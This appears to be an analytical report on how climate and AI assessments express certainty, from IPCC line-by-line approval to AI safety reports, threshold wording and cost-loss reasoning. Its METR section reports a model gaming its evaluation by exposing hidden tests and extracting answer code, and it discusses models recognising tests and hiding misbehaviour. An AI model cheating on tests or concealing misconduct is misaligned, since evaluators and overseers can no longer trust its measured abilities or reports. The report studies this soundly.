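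Working Group I met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary of its second report. One chapter, led by the American climate scientist Ben Santer, covered whether researchers could detect a human influence on the climate. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, two oil exporters, resisted a firm conclusion and wanted the summary to stress how uncertain the evidence was. De Pryck cites research documenting many similar attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States, in the IPCC's early years, to keep attention on the remaining doubts.

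The draft described the human influence as "appreciable". After a long argument over alternatives, the plenary accepted "discernible", a suggestion from Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair. The new word meant that the influence could be detected, but no longer suggested that it was large enough to matter. Santer's chapter supported a claim about detection far better than any claim about size, so the objectors probably made the sentence more accurate by weakening it.

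The worst trouble came after the session, when Santer revised his chapter to address late comments and match the approved summary. He removed a concluding section and several passages expressing doubt. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review by removing the passages after governments had accepted the chapter. Santer and about forty colleagues replied that reviewers had asked for the changes, that the IPCC's rules allowed them, and that the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

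Even after governments have approved the summary and accepted the full report, the report's authors may still make substantial changes to the chapters, but only to match the summary, and they must list those changes in writing for the Panel. The IPCC describes this as an ordinary step before publication. It is sensible when delegates have caught a mistake, but it weakens the claim that the chapters are an independent check on the summary. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the authors corrected the chapters to fit the summary or the other way round. The written list at least lets an outsider find out, which Santer's critics in 1996 could not easily do.

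### Berlin, 2014

Working Group III met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve its summary on limiting climate change. The draft contained charts that divided global greenhouse gas emissions among countries grouped by region or income. Several developing countries, including Saudi Arabia, China and Brazil, objected to these charts.

The objectors feared that others would quote an approved IPCC chart as an argument for new obligations. The 1992 UN climate convention divides countries into an industrialised group, which was to act first, and everyone else. A chart that grouped countries by income would show how fast emissions were rising in middle-income countries, which belonged to the second group. Negotiators were about to decide in Paris how much each country should do.

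According to Mach and colleagues, the final version dropped three whole figures and ten panels that used these country groupings. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Among other things, governments disputed a paragraph in that section on how well the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had worked. The treaty set emission limits only for industrialised countries, so judging it also meant judging the old division between industrialised and developing countries.

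Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed text whenever it made any single government uncomfortable. In some cases, he wrote, objections from one or two countries had been enough to remove it. He didn't blame the delegates, since they were doing their job, but he thought "Summary by Policymakers" would be a more accurate title than "Summary for Policymakers".

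The Berlin delegates controlled only the Summary for Policymakers, the shortest of the assessment's three versions. Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* puts each full volume at about 2,000 pages, each technical summary at fewer than 100, and the Summary for Policymakers at about a third of that. The missing analysis of emissions by income group stayed in the chapters and the technical summary. A negotiator could still look it up there, but could no longer present it as something all governments had agreed to.

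Politically sensitive text can survive line-by-line approval. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed Working Group I's text on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had heard rumours of this resistance and made sure beforehand that they could back up every sentence in the chapter. The carbon budget text was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. The text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words in the draft to 275 in the final version.

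The difference probably arose because the authors had a stronger defence for the carbon budget than for sorting countries by income. The budget rests on a nearly linear physical relationship between total emissions and temperature, so a delegate who denies it has to dispute the physics. Sorting countries by income is one of several reasonable ways to present the same data, so no author could insist that consistency with the chapter required it. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who all helped write the Berlin report, concluded that scientists should work out in advance how governments will read such a chart and look for a presentation that everyone can accept.

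The skill of the people in the room matters too. In 2014, Working Group II's plenary approved a box on the dangers that the climate convention aims to prevent. The box grew from 445 to 593 words during long discussions. Later that year, the Synthesis Report's plenary deleted a much shorter box on the same subject.

### Nairobi, 2025

The Global Environment Outlook is the UN Environment Programme's main assessment of the state of the planet. Every edition since 1997 had come with a summary for policymakers that governments negotiated line by line, but the seventh, in 2025, did not.

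UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* reports that 287 experts from 82 countries were involved. Governments reviewed drafts of the summary in two rounds, the second ending in October. They then met in Nairobi for five days at the end of that month and could not agree. Written review in advance, which the InterAcademy Council had proposed for the IPCC, was not enough to prevent the breakdown.

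The news agency AFP, which saw minutes of the meeting, reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, while other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies (*Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, eNCA). Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment and had earlier chaired the IPCC, counted perhaps five or ten contentious points. He told BBC News (republished by Kapital FM) that the US had stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference and rejected most of the report. He accused a few countries of having "hijacked the process".

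Inger Andersen, who heads the UN Environment Programme, called the outcome regrettable but defended governments' right to disagree. She also said nobody could question the report's integrity. The full text, about 1,240 pages long, came out on 9 December with its energy findings intact, including the need for a complete transformation of the energy system.

Watson told The New Indian Express in *Climate science is not a hoax, don't gamble* that his team had used helpful comments from supportive governments to turn the draft into an executive summary for the report, which was basically the same document without government approval. He thought little had been lost, since the countries that blocked it "weren't going to use it anyway". *Největší environmentální analýza OSN za 5 let* (2026), in the Czech magazine Průmyslová ekologie, went further and suggested that the summary had more scientific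 integrity because it was free of political interference.

Watson's argument has some force for readers who want to know what the experts found. They got a clear summary less than six weeks after the meeting failed. But without approval, the summary is less useful in negotiations, where an approved text is valuable because a reluctant government has signed it. A summary that only sympathetic governments would have approved gives them nothing new to use against the others. The United States did not want to be bound anyway. When the UN Environment Assembly closed in December, the US delegation dissociated itself from all the Assembly's decisions and resolutions and from its ministerial declaration, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

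### Is ownership worth the price?

Defenders of line-by-line approval mostly talk about ownership. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told heads of government in 2009 that their governments had approved the 2007 report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Field told Inside Climate News (*Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*) that the approval process was "a little jewel", the only place where scientists could test their explanations on governments. In *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016), Katharine Mach also defended the process, though it was exhausting, because agreeing on every sentence gives researchers and governments a shared stake in the science.

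Approval does seem to discourage later disputes in one important setting, the UN climate talks. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) observes that negotiators there usually don't question what an approved summary contains. The talks also run on consensus, so without an agreed account of the science, a single delegation could use every meeting to reopen the question of whether humans are warming the planet. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

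But ownership commits governments to less than Pachauri implied. In October 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then put on the meeting's record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Two months later, at the annual climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. None of the four had to argue that the summary was wrong. Approving a summary makes it harder for a government to dispute the science, but doesn't oblige it to act.

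A delegate's approval also doesn't inform the rest of the state about the science. The survey *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that members of the British parliament underestimated how soon global emissions would have to peak, although a British delegation had agreed to the summary of the science. This is unsurprising because most members of parliament have never seen an approval session, but it suggests that "governments" in the ownership argument often means a few officials.

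Critics also complain that approval makes the text vague. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of one IPCC lead author, describes how scientists may avoid clear statements after several rounds of critical comments. Before any delegate speaks, IPCC authors study the written comments to learn which statements a government will refuse to accept, and De Pryck notes that they may censor themselves as a result. Comparing drafts cannot reveal this self-censorship, because the bolder sentence was never in the draft. The figures from Mach and colleagues therefore understate the influence of governments by an unknown amount.

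Governments seem to have rarely managed to get a false statement into a summary. The consistency test and the authors' presence are good at preventing that, and the politics shows up mainly in what the summary leaves out. John Houghton, who co-chaired Working Group I at the time of Madrid, went further in 2007, claiming that nobody had ever changed a summary for political or ideological reasons, which is hard to believe after Berlin. Most interventions are more mundane, however. De Pryck observes that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some give abstract proposals a badly needed reality check.

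Watson says that one, two or three countries can block everything in the UN system, and he is partly right. That was true of the Nairobi summary, which could only go ahead by consensus. The IPCC's principles do let a chair get round a lone objector by recording the objection in a footnote, and doing this more often would give governments less reason to hold out. But a footnote would put the government on public record against the science, and the IPCC might lose its cooperation for years. Chairs have generally preferred to cut the disputed paragraph.

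David Victor, who worked on the Berlin report, and his colleagues want the technical summaries to receive more attention, since governments don't negotiate their wording. Victor and the geographer Mike Hulme have separately proposed moving the most political questions into a parallel process outside the IPCC. Making more use of the technical summaries looks easier, because journalists and officials can start reading them without anyone's permission. Changing the approval procedure would need the agreement of all the governments that now benefit from it.

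### The Seventh Assessment and the American withdrawal

Governments have not even agreed on when the next reports should appear. At several sessions in 2024 and 2025, the European Union, small island states and others wanted the three main volumes of the Seventh Assessment Report ready for the 2028 global stocktake, when countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others wanted more time, arguing that a hurried schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to contribute. Buck and colleagues expect the cycle to end in 2029 or 2030. In October 2026, National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* still described the timing as uncertain.

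The argument about developing countries has merit, but a delay also obviously suits a government that expects an uncomfortable stocktake. Reports that arrive after 2028 can't influence the stocktake. Such a government achieves more by holding up the timetable than by deleting a paragraph, and it doesn't have to dispute any findings.

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. American delegates had already missed the IPCC's session in Hangzhou in February 2025. It is not clear that the order ends US membership of the IPCC in law, because the IPCC defines its members as the countries that belong to the United Nations or to the World Meteorological Organization, and the United States is still in the UN. In practice the order ends American participation and funding,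 but a later president could apparently send a delegation back without applying to rejoin. American scientists can still write chapters, because observer organisations, as well as governments, may nominate authors.

The US withdrawal could help or hurt approval sessions. Without the present administration there to object, the remaining delegates may reach agreement sooner. But Saudi Arabia and the other regular objectors will still be there, and the next plenaries will lack a delegation that has at times been a powerful counterweight to them. Watson recalls that under Clinton, Obama and Biden, the United States argued for taking climate change seriously while oil exporters resisted.

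The summaries will also lose some of the authority that approval is supposed to give them. Future American negotiators will be able to say truthfully that their government never agreed to the text, which they could not say about any earlier assessment. Despite its absence, the United States could still intervene late, as Watson described in Nairobi, as long as it counts as a member. The approval session for the IPCC's special report on cities, planned for 2027, will probably be the first test of this.

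## How do AI safety reports and AI developers express certainty?

The two main international reports on AI use many of the IPCC's words without its definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a glossary of more than a hundred terms, which defines "risk" and "probabilistic" but not "likely", "plausible" or "confidence". Its introduction doesn't explain how the writers chose such words. The UN Panel's report doesn't define a scale either. AI developers and the organisations that test their models also state whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and these statements can be just as hard to interpret.

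### What "likely" covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "likely" for claims of very different strength. It forecasts that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and estimates that OpenAI "likely" trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. It also warns that safety measures will "likely" fail to prevent some AI-related incidents. This last claim is practically certain, because the report describes incidents that existing measures failed to prevent.

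Unlike IPCC and American intelligence reports, the AI report has no table linking its terms to probabilities, so readers can't tell whether its forecast about automation means 60% or 99%. That difference would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on retraining workers.

The glossary defines "risk" as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, so a "high" risk may be a minor harm that is likely or a disaster that is unlikely. A fault with a 50% chance of costing a company £2,000 has the same expected loss, £1,000, as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing it £1 million, and a developer could reasonably give both the same rating. If that rating were "low", a reader who took "low risk" to mean "improbable" would be wrong about the first fault.

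The report grades its evidence in ordinary prose. It describes the evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, as robust, and the evidence for risks from future capabilities as coming from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It calls the evidence on whether AI can automate AI research "mixed". On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than people when the task took two hours and worse when it took eight. The report notes that such tests leave out much of what slows real research, such as unclear goals and long waits for results.

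This is often more useful than an IPCC rating, because readers couldn't tell from "medium evidence" what was missing. But it makes findings harder to compare. "Mixed" evidence in one chapter and "limited" evidence in another may be equally strong, or one may be much weaker.

Some statements have no certainty term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. But the same passage warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The claim about current systems therefore doesn't seem to meet the IPCC's standard for a statement of fact.

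### Four "plausible" futures

For progress up to 2030, the writers use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that struggle to learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
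| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The paper calls all four scenarios "plausible" and reports "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. Since the scenarios cover roughly the whole range of outcomes, their probabilities should add up to about 100%. They could be 25% each, or 85% for one and 5% for each of the others, and "plausible" would fit either case. A minister would prepare very differently for a 5% chance of dramatic acceleration than for an 85% chance.

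This restraint is defensible, and both Kent's rule for "possible" and the IPCC's guidance would support it. If experts can't rank the scenarios, it is more honest to describe what would lead to each one, as the OECD does. For example, progress might stall if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or accelerate if AI coding assistants contributed more and more to AI development.

But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also contains odds on a closely related question. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. The estimate rose to only 18% even assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers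 on month-long projects.

On the IPCC's scale, the experts' 20% would be "unlikely" and the superforecasters' 8% "very unlikely". Neither figure is a probability for the OECD's acceleration scenario, which describes what AI can do in 2030, not how fast it got there. Still, they give readers a much better idea of what some forecasters think than "plausible" does. It was also right to print both figures, because an average of 14% would have hidden that one group's probability was more than twice the other's. Readers of the executive summary alone see neither figure and learn only that acceleration is plausible.

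Another forecast shows that numbers make predictions easier to check against results. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The United Nations report, published five months later, gives a top score of 88% in 2026. The forecast and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, but progress was clearly faster than the experts' median estimate.

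The experts may still have been well calibrated, since a single outcome can't show whether a 50% forecast was a good one. To judge how much the result should surprise them, a reader would need to know what chance they gave to a score of 88% by 2026. A 20% chance would make the result unremarkable, but a 1% chance would suggest that they had seriously underestimated the pace of progress.

Statements with "could" are almost impossible to score. In a box of key points, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. The report then calculates that computing power would grow about 3,000-fold if the recent rate, a factor of five each year, continued until 2030, and describes this rate as technically feasible. Fivefold annual growth produces a 125-fold increase after three years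 and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so the two estimates may just assume different starting dates. But "could" sets neither a minimum nor a maximum, so the wording doesn't alert a reader to the 25-fold difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges in its conclusion that contributors disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate. It also reports "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings, including that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated and that current risk management is insufficient. This convergence sounds like the IPCC's "high agreement", but it describes only the people who worked on the report, not everyone who studies the question.

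### Three descriptions of acceleration

The United Nations report describes the speed of AI progress in three ways:

| Place in the report | Wording | Areas covered | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress" | some | stated as fact |
| Opening chapter | "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities" | no limit given | stated as fact |
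| Findings on AI science | "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" | AI capabilities in general | left open |

These sentences are consistent if the Panel meant that measurements show some capabilities improving at a rising rate, but that it is unsure whether this is true of AI as a whole. That would be a sensible finding, but the Panel didn't state it. As a result, ministers can accurately quote "show" to argue for acting or "potentially" to argue for waiting.

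The sources cited for these sentences make their wording harder to understand. To support the phrase "show accelerating AI capabilities", the Panel cites a study of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier version of that study for the finding that this length doubled roughly every seven months over the past six years, which is fast but steady growth, not acceleration.

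The Panel uses the more cautious "potentially accelerating" beside its better evidence and "show" with the steady trend, the reverse of what a reader would expect. In the chart beside "potentially accelerating", task length doubles every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards, so a year's growth rises from a factor of about 3.5 to about 6. In the same chart, the best score on an index of roughly 40 AI tests rises by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.

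The executive summary has a similar ambiguity. It gives the doubling time as "every four to seven months", which could mean that researchers are unsure of a constant rate, or that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. Only the second would mean that the pace is accelerating. The chart suggests the second meaning, but the summary's readers don't see the chart.

The United Nations report's wording also varies on other subjects, which suggests that the Panel's members had no common rules for expressing certainty. Its executive summary says AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings, while the main text says AI "can cut" that work by the same amount. The main text presents the saving as established, although the summary expresses doubt about whether it happened.

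The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* makes one claim considerably stronger than the report does. According to the page, the central warning is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. In the report, the Panel writes that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" and that the shortage of timely evidence is "serious but not insurmountable". The report's wording leaves open the possibility of catching up, which "cannot" rules out.

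The two reports also describe AI's future differently. The first treats a halt in progress as plausible. The United Nations report's main takeaway on AI science is that the field is advancing rapidly towards more autonomous systems and "ultimately, self-improving systems". The word "ultimately" sets no date, and the sentence has no "may" or "could". But in the detailed findings, which fewer people will read, the Panel includes self-improving agents only among "possible" long-term developments.

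With a fixed vocabulary, the Panel would have had to settle these questions. To take an invented example, it might have written that "the length of software tasks that AI can complete has very likely grown faster since October 2024 than before (medium confidence)". Members would then have had to choose a measure, a starting date, a probability and a rating for the evidence, which would have exposed any hidden disagreement of the kind Kent found on his Board.

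### A call for calibrated language

A week after the Panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden asked for much the same thing. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), criticises the report for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" although the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement. They want the report to set out members' competing views, with the basis for each, and to use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence for each view is.

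Tucker and colleagues also ask the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including how it handles minority views and how much support counts as a consensus. The method matters at least as much as the vocabulary. The Panel has 40 members, and "broad consensus" could mean that 38 accepted a sentence or that 25 did. Readers would also want to know if the five members who know most about a subject were among those who objected.

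The Panel's disclaimer describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The Panel also wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which leaves open the possibility that all 40 do. Tucker and colleagues misquote this as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member withholds endorsement from at least one point.

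"Smoothed" is a fair description of how the Panel treats acceleration, but the United Nations report's chapter on the economy gives the kind of detail that Tucker and colleagues ask for. It sets out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more. It contrasts American data, in which young workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground, with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, which found that most of the disagreement about economic effects remained when respondents considered the same scenario for AI progress.

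Giving a number instead of a word removes one ambiguity, but the wording can still leave unclear what the number measures. The survey's main result is a median of 1.2% a year for 2030. The Panel presents this as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote, which would also include growth unrelated to AI.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own models. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this. A simple first step would be to mark such sources in the reference list, which the Panel does not do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts an asterisk beside every source that was published by an AI company or has a majority of authors who work at one, so readers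 can see when a claim about AI progress depends on the companies' own research.

Calibrated terms alone wouldn't reveal disagreement. If half the Panel thought acceleration was nearly certain and half thought it was doubtful, the members could compromise on "medium confidence", which would hide the split. Readers need the competing views as well as the rating, so it makes sense that the critics ask for both.

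### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers express certainty mainly through thresholds. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated documents setting out what they will do if their models reach certain levels of capability or risk. A company then has to decide whether a new model has reached such a level, and the form of its answer matters a great deal:

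| Statement | What the speaker is claiming | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has reached the threshold" | The capability exists | Evidence that the model lacks it |
| "We are treating the model as if it had" | The company has chosen to be careful | Evidence that the company isn't taking the precautions |
| "We cannot rule out that it has" | The tests so far leave the question open | Evidence that those tests had already settled it |
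| "We do not believe it has" | The capability is probably absent | A demonstration of the capability |

Only "has reached" and "do not believe it has" commit the speaker to a view about the model. A company could honestly write "cannot rule out" whether it puts the chance at 2% or 70%. It could also write it after very little testing, since limited testing rules out little. The statement would still be true if the model later proved harmless.

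In 2025, several companies released AI models with extra safeguards because of concerns about biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* words their stated reason differently in two places. In one, testing "could not rule out" that the models could "meaningfully help" novices develop such weapons. In the other, the companies were "unable to confidently rule out" that the models could "assist" them. "Confidently" matters because a company might think the danger improbable and still not be confident enough to rule it out. "Meaningfully" also matters, because a model that explains a textbook chapter to a novice has assisted them but may not have meaningfully helped.

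Developers have a good reason to use such cautious wording. One success proves that a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate on each attempt is $p$, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.05.$$

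The testers can therefore be fairly sure that the model succeeds less than about 5% of the time. But an attacker who can try a thousand times might still get through, and the calculation applies only to the prompts the testers used. The safety report points out that performance depends heavily on the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

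A case in the United Nations report shows that a long run of clean tests can be misleading. In 2026 an AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software used around the world to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting the flaw. The discovery also shows that establishing that a capability exists is much easier than ruling it out. Anthropic's Mythos model and others like it demonstrated that they could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers by finding many of them.

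Taking precautions before there is proof is sensible when the possible harm is great. But if a developer adds the same safeguards whether it says a model "has reached" a dangerous capability or says it "cannot rule out" that capability, readers can't tell from the safeguards whether the developer thinks the danger is nearly certain or remote. Without claiming knowledge it lacks, the developer could also publish how many attempts its testers made, how many succeeded, and roughly how likely its experts think it is that the model has the capability.

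### Three results from one set of tests

A precise figure can also rest on very weak evidence. In June, METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model's cheating made this difficult. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

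By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol included code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
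|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven working weeks. The interval for the middle estimate is wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years, because excluding the cheating also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

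The standard result's confidence interval, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other estimates. A confidence interval allows for chance variation in the results, assuming the method is right. It doesn't allow for doubt about whether cheating should count as failure, which matters far more here than chance variation. Working Group I allowed for a similar doubt about its climate models in 2013.

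METR published all three estimates and said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. In the IPCC's terms, it gave numerical ranges with low confidence. This was much better than publishing only the 11.3-hour estimate, which its usual method would have justified.

The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 24 times the lowest, depending on the scoring method. That is a gap of between four and five doublings. At the recent rate in the UN Panel's chart, one doubling every 4.6 months, it would be about 21 months of progress. A chart of time horizons could therefore show the model as ordinary or as a large leap, depending on one decision about scoring.

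Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a news report on the evaluation, explained the problem well with an analogy. If a scale reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and more than 3,000 pounds when you're in boots, you should question the scale. But the article also used the standard estimate to rank the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Had METR counted cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have appeared far ahead of Opus 4.6. People tend to keep using a published number for comparisons even after reading that they shouldn't rely on it.

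METR answered the threshold question despite the poor measurement. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that the model had reached "Critical", a level that OpenAI defines for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, rather than on the time horizon. This evidence suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

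An evaluator can be unsure of a number but fairly sure of a classification if nearly all the plausible values fall on the same side of the threshold. But METR gave no probability, so a reader can't tell whether "do not believe" means a 30% or a 1% chance of being wrong. Some of the evidence also came from OpenAI, so the judgement depends partly on what the developer chose to share.

The finding that a model can't fully automate AI research doesn't show whether AI is speeding that research up. A company might work twice as fast with AI's help while its staff still do much of the research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the acceleration of AI research as a separate subject, which includes how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside a company. Testers can't learn that from a model's scores alone.

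METR explained what would change its mind about whether the model might be pursuing harmful aims, which few statements about AI risk do. It found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and would probably notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. A developer that reports "no evidence" of dangerous behaviour may therefore have a safer model or one that is better at avoiding detection. METR thinks testers will need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which, and they don't get that access in an ordinary evaluation before release.

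## Should a declaration of AI acceleration state a probability or a finding?

The main argument for publishing a probability is that a government needs to be surer that AI progress is accelerating before it takes some actions than others. Hiring more people to test models costs little, but making developers halt large training runs until inspectors have checked them would be very expensive if the alarm proved false. Weather forecasters have a simple rule that makes this argument exact.

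### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$ that would otherwise follow if some event happened. A decision-maker who takes the precaution pays $C$ whatever happens. One who doesn't take it loses $L$ with probability $p$, an expected loss of $pL$. The precaution is cheaper on average when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers spend an hour chasing a wolf and each villager's time is worth $10 an hour, responding costs $60. If the wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false.

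Now imagine that an expert body puts the chance of a defined acceleration in AI progress at 70%. Each of three governments would lose £10 billion if it were unprepared, and each could prevent that loss, but at different costs:

| Government | Cost of acting | Cost-loss ratio | Expected loss from waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2 billion | 0.2 | £7 billion | act |
| B | £5 billion | 0.5 | £7 billion | act |
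| C | £8 billion | 0.8 | £7 billion | wait |

If the body announced only that acceleration was under way, and all three acted on the announcement, C would spend £1 billion more than it should expect to save. If the body said nothing because it was less than 90% sure, and all three therefore did nothing, A would be £5 billion worse off on average and B £2 billion.

The size of the damage depends on the probability. These are the three governments' combined expected costs:

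| Probability of acceleration | Each follows its own ratio | All act | None acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £8 billion | £15 billion | £9 billion |
| 50% | £12 billion | £15 billion | £15 billion |
| 70% | £14 billion | £15 billion | £21 billion |

If the probability is 30% or 70%, the better of the two verdicts would cost the governments only £1 billion more than a published probability would. At 50%, either verdict would cost them £3 billion more. So a yes-or-no finding does the most harm when the evidence is evenly balanced, or when the body's own standard of proof leads it to the wrong verdict for most of its audience.

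The same problem arises inside one government, because cheap measures have low ratios and drastic ones have high ratios. A minister who reads "70%" can approve the new testers without halting training runs. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, similarly notes that probabilities let people act at whatever probability level suits their costs, while a yes-or-no forecast leaves them only the choice to follow or ignore it.

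The rule's $L$ should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for AI. The simple version also assumes that the decision can't wait, but a government that expects much better evidence in three months may do better to wait, even if the probability is above its ratio. The rule also needs a well-calibrated source. If events that the body calls 70% likely happen only 40% of the time, government B pays £5 billion to avoid an expected loss of £4 billion.

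### Who decides how much certainty is enough?

A body that issues yes-or-no findings has to choose how sure it must be before it says yes. Philosophers discuss this choice in terms of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How serious that risk is depends on the consequences of the error.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that deciding whether to accept a hypothesis makes ethics part of science. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable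 chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves.

Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis requires a judgement about how bad a mistake would be, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine give a certain probability that it is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. The scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

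Under the cost-loss rule, the doctor and the vet have different ratios of cost to loss. Roulston and Smith draw the same conclusion about weather services, which make hidden assumptions about their users' costs whenever they issue an unqualified warning.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty and that his picture looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without a probability beside them, much as the IPCC eventually stopped attaching one to the finding that people have warmed the climate.

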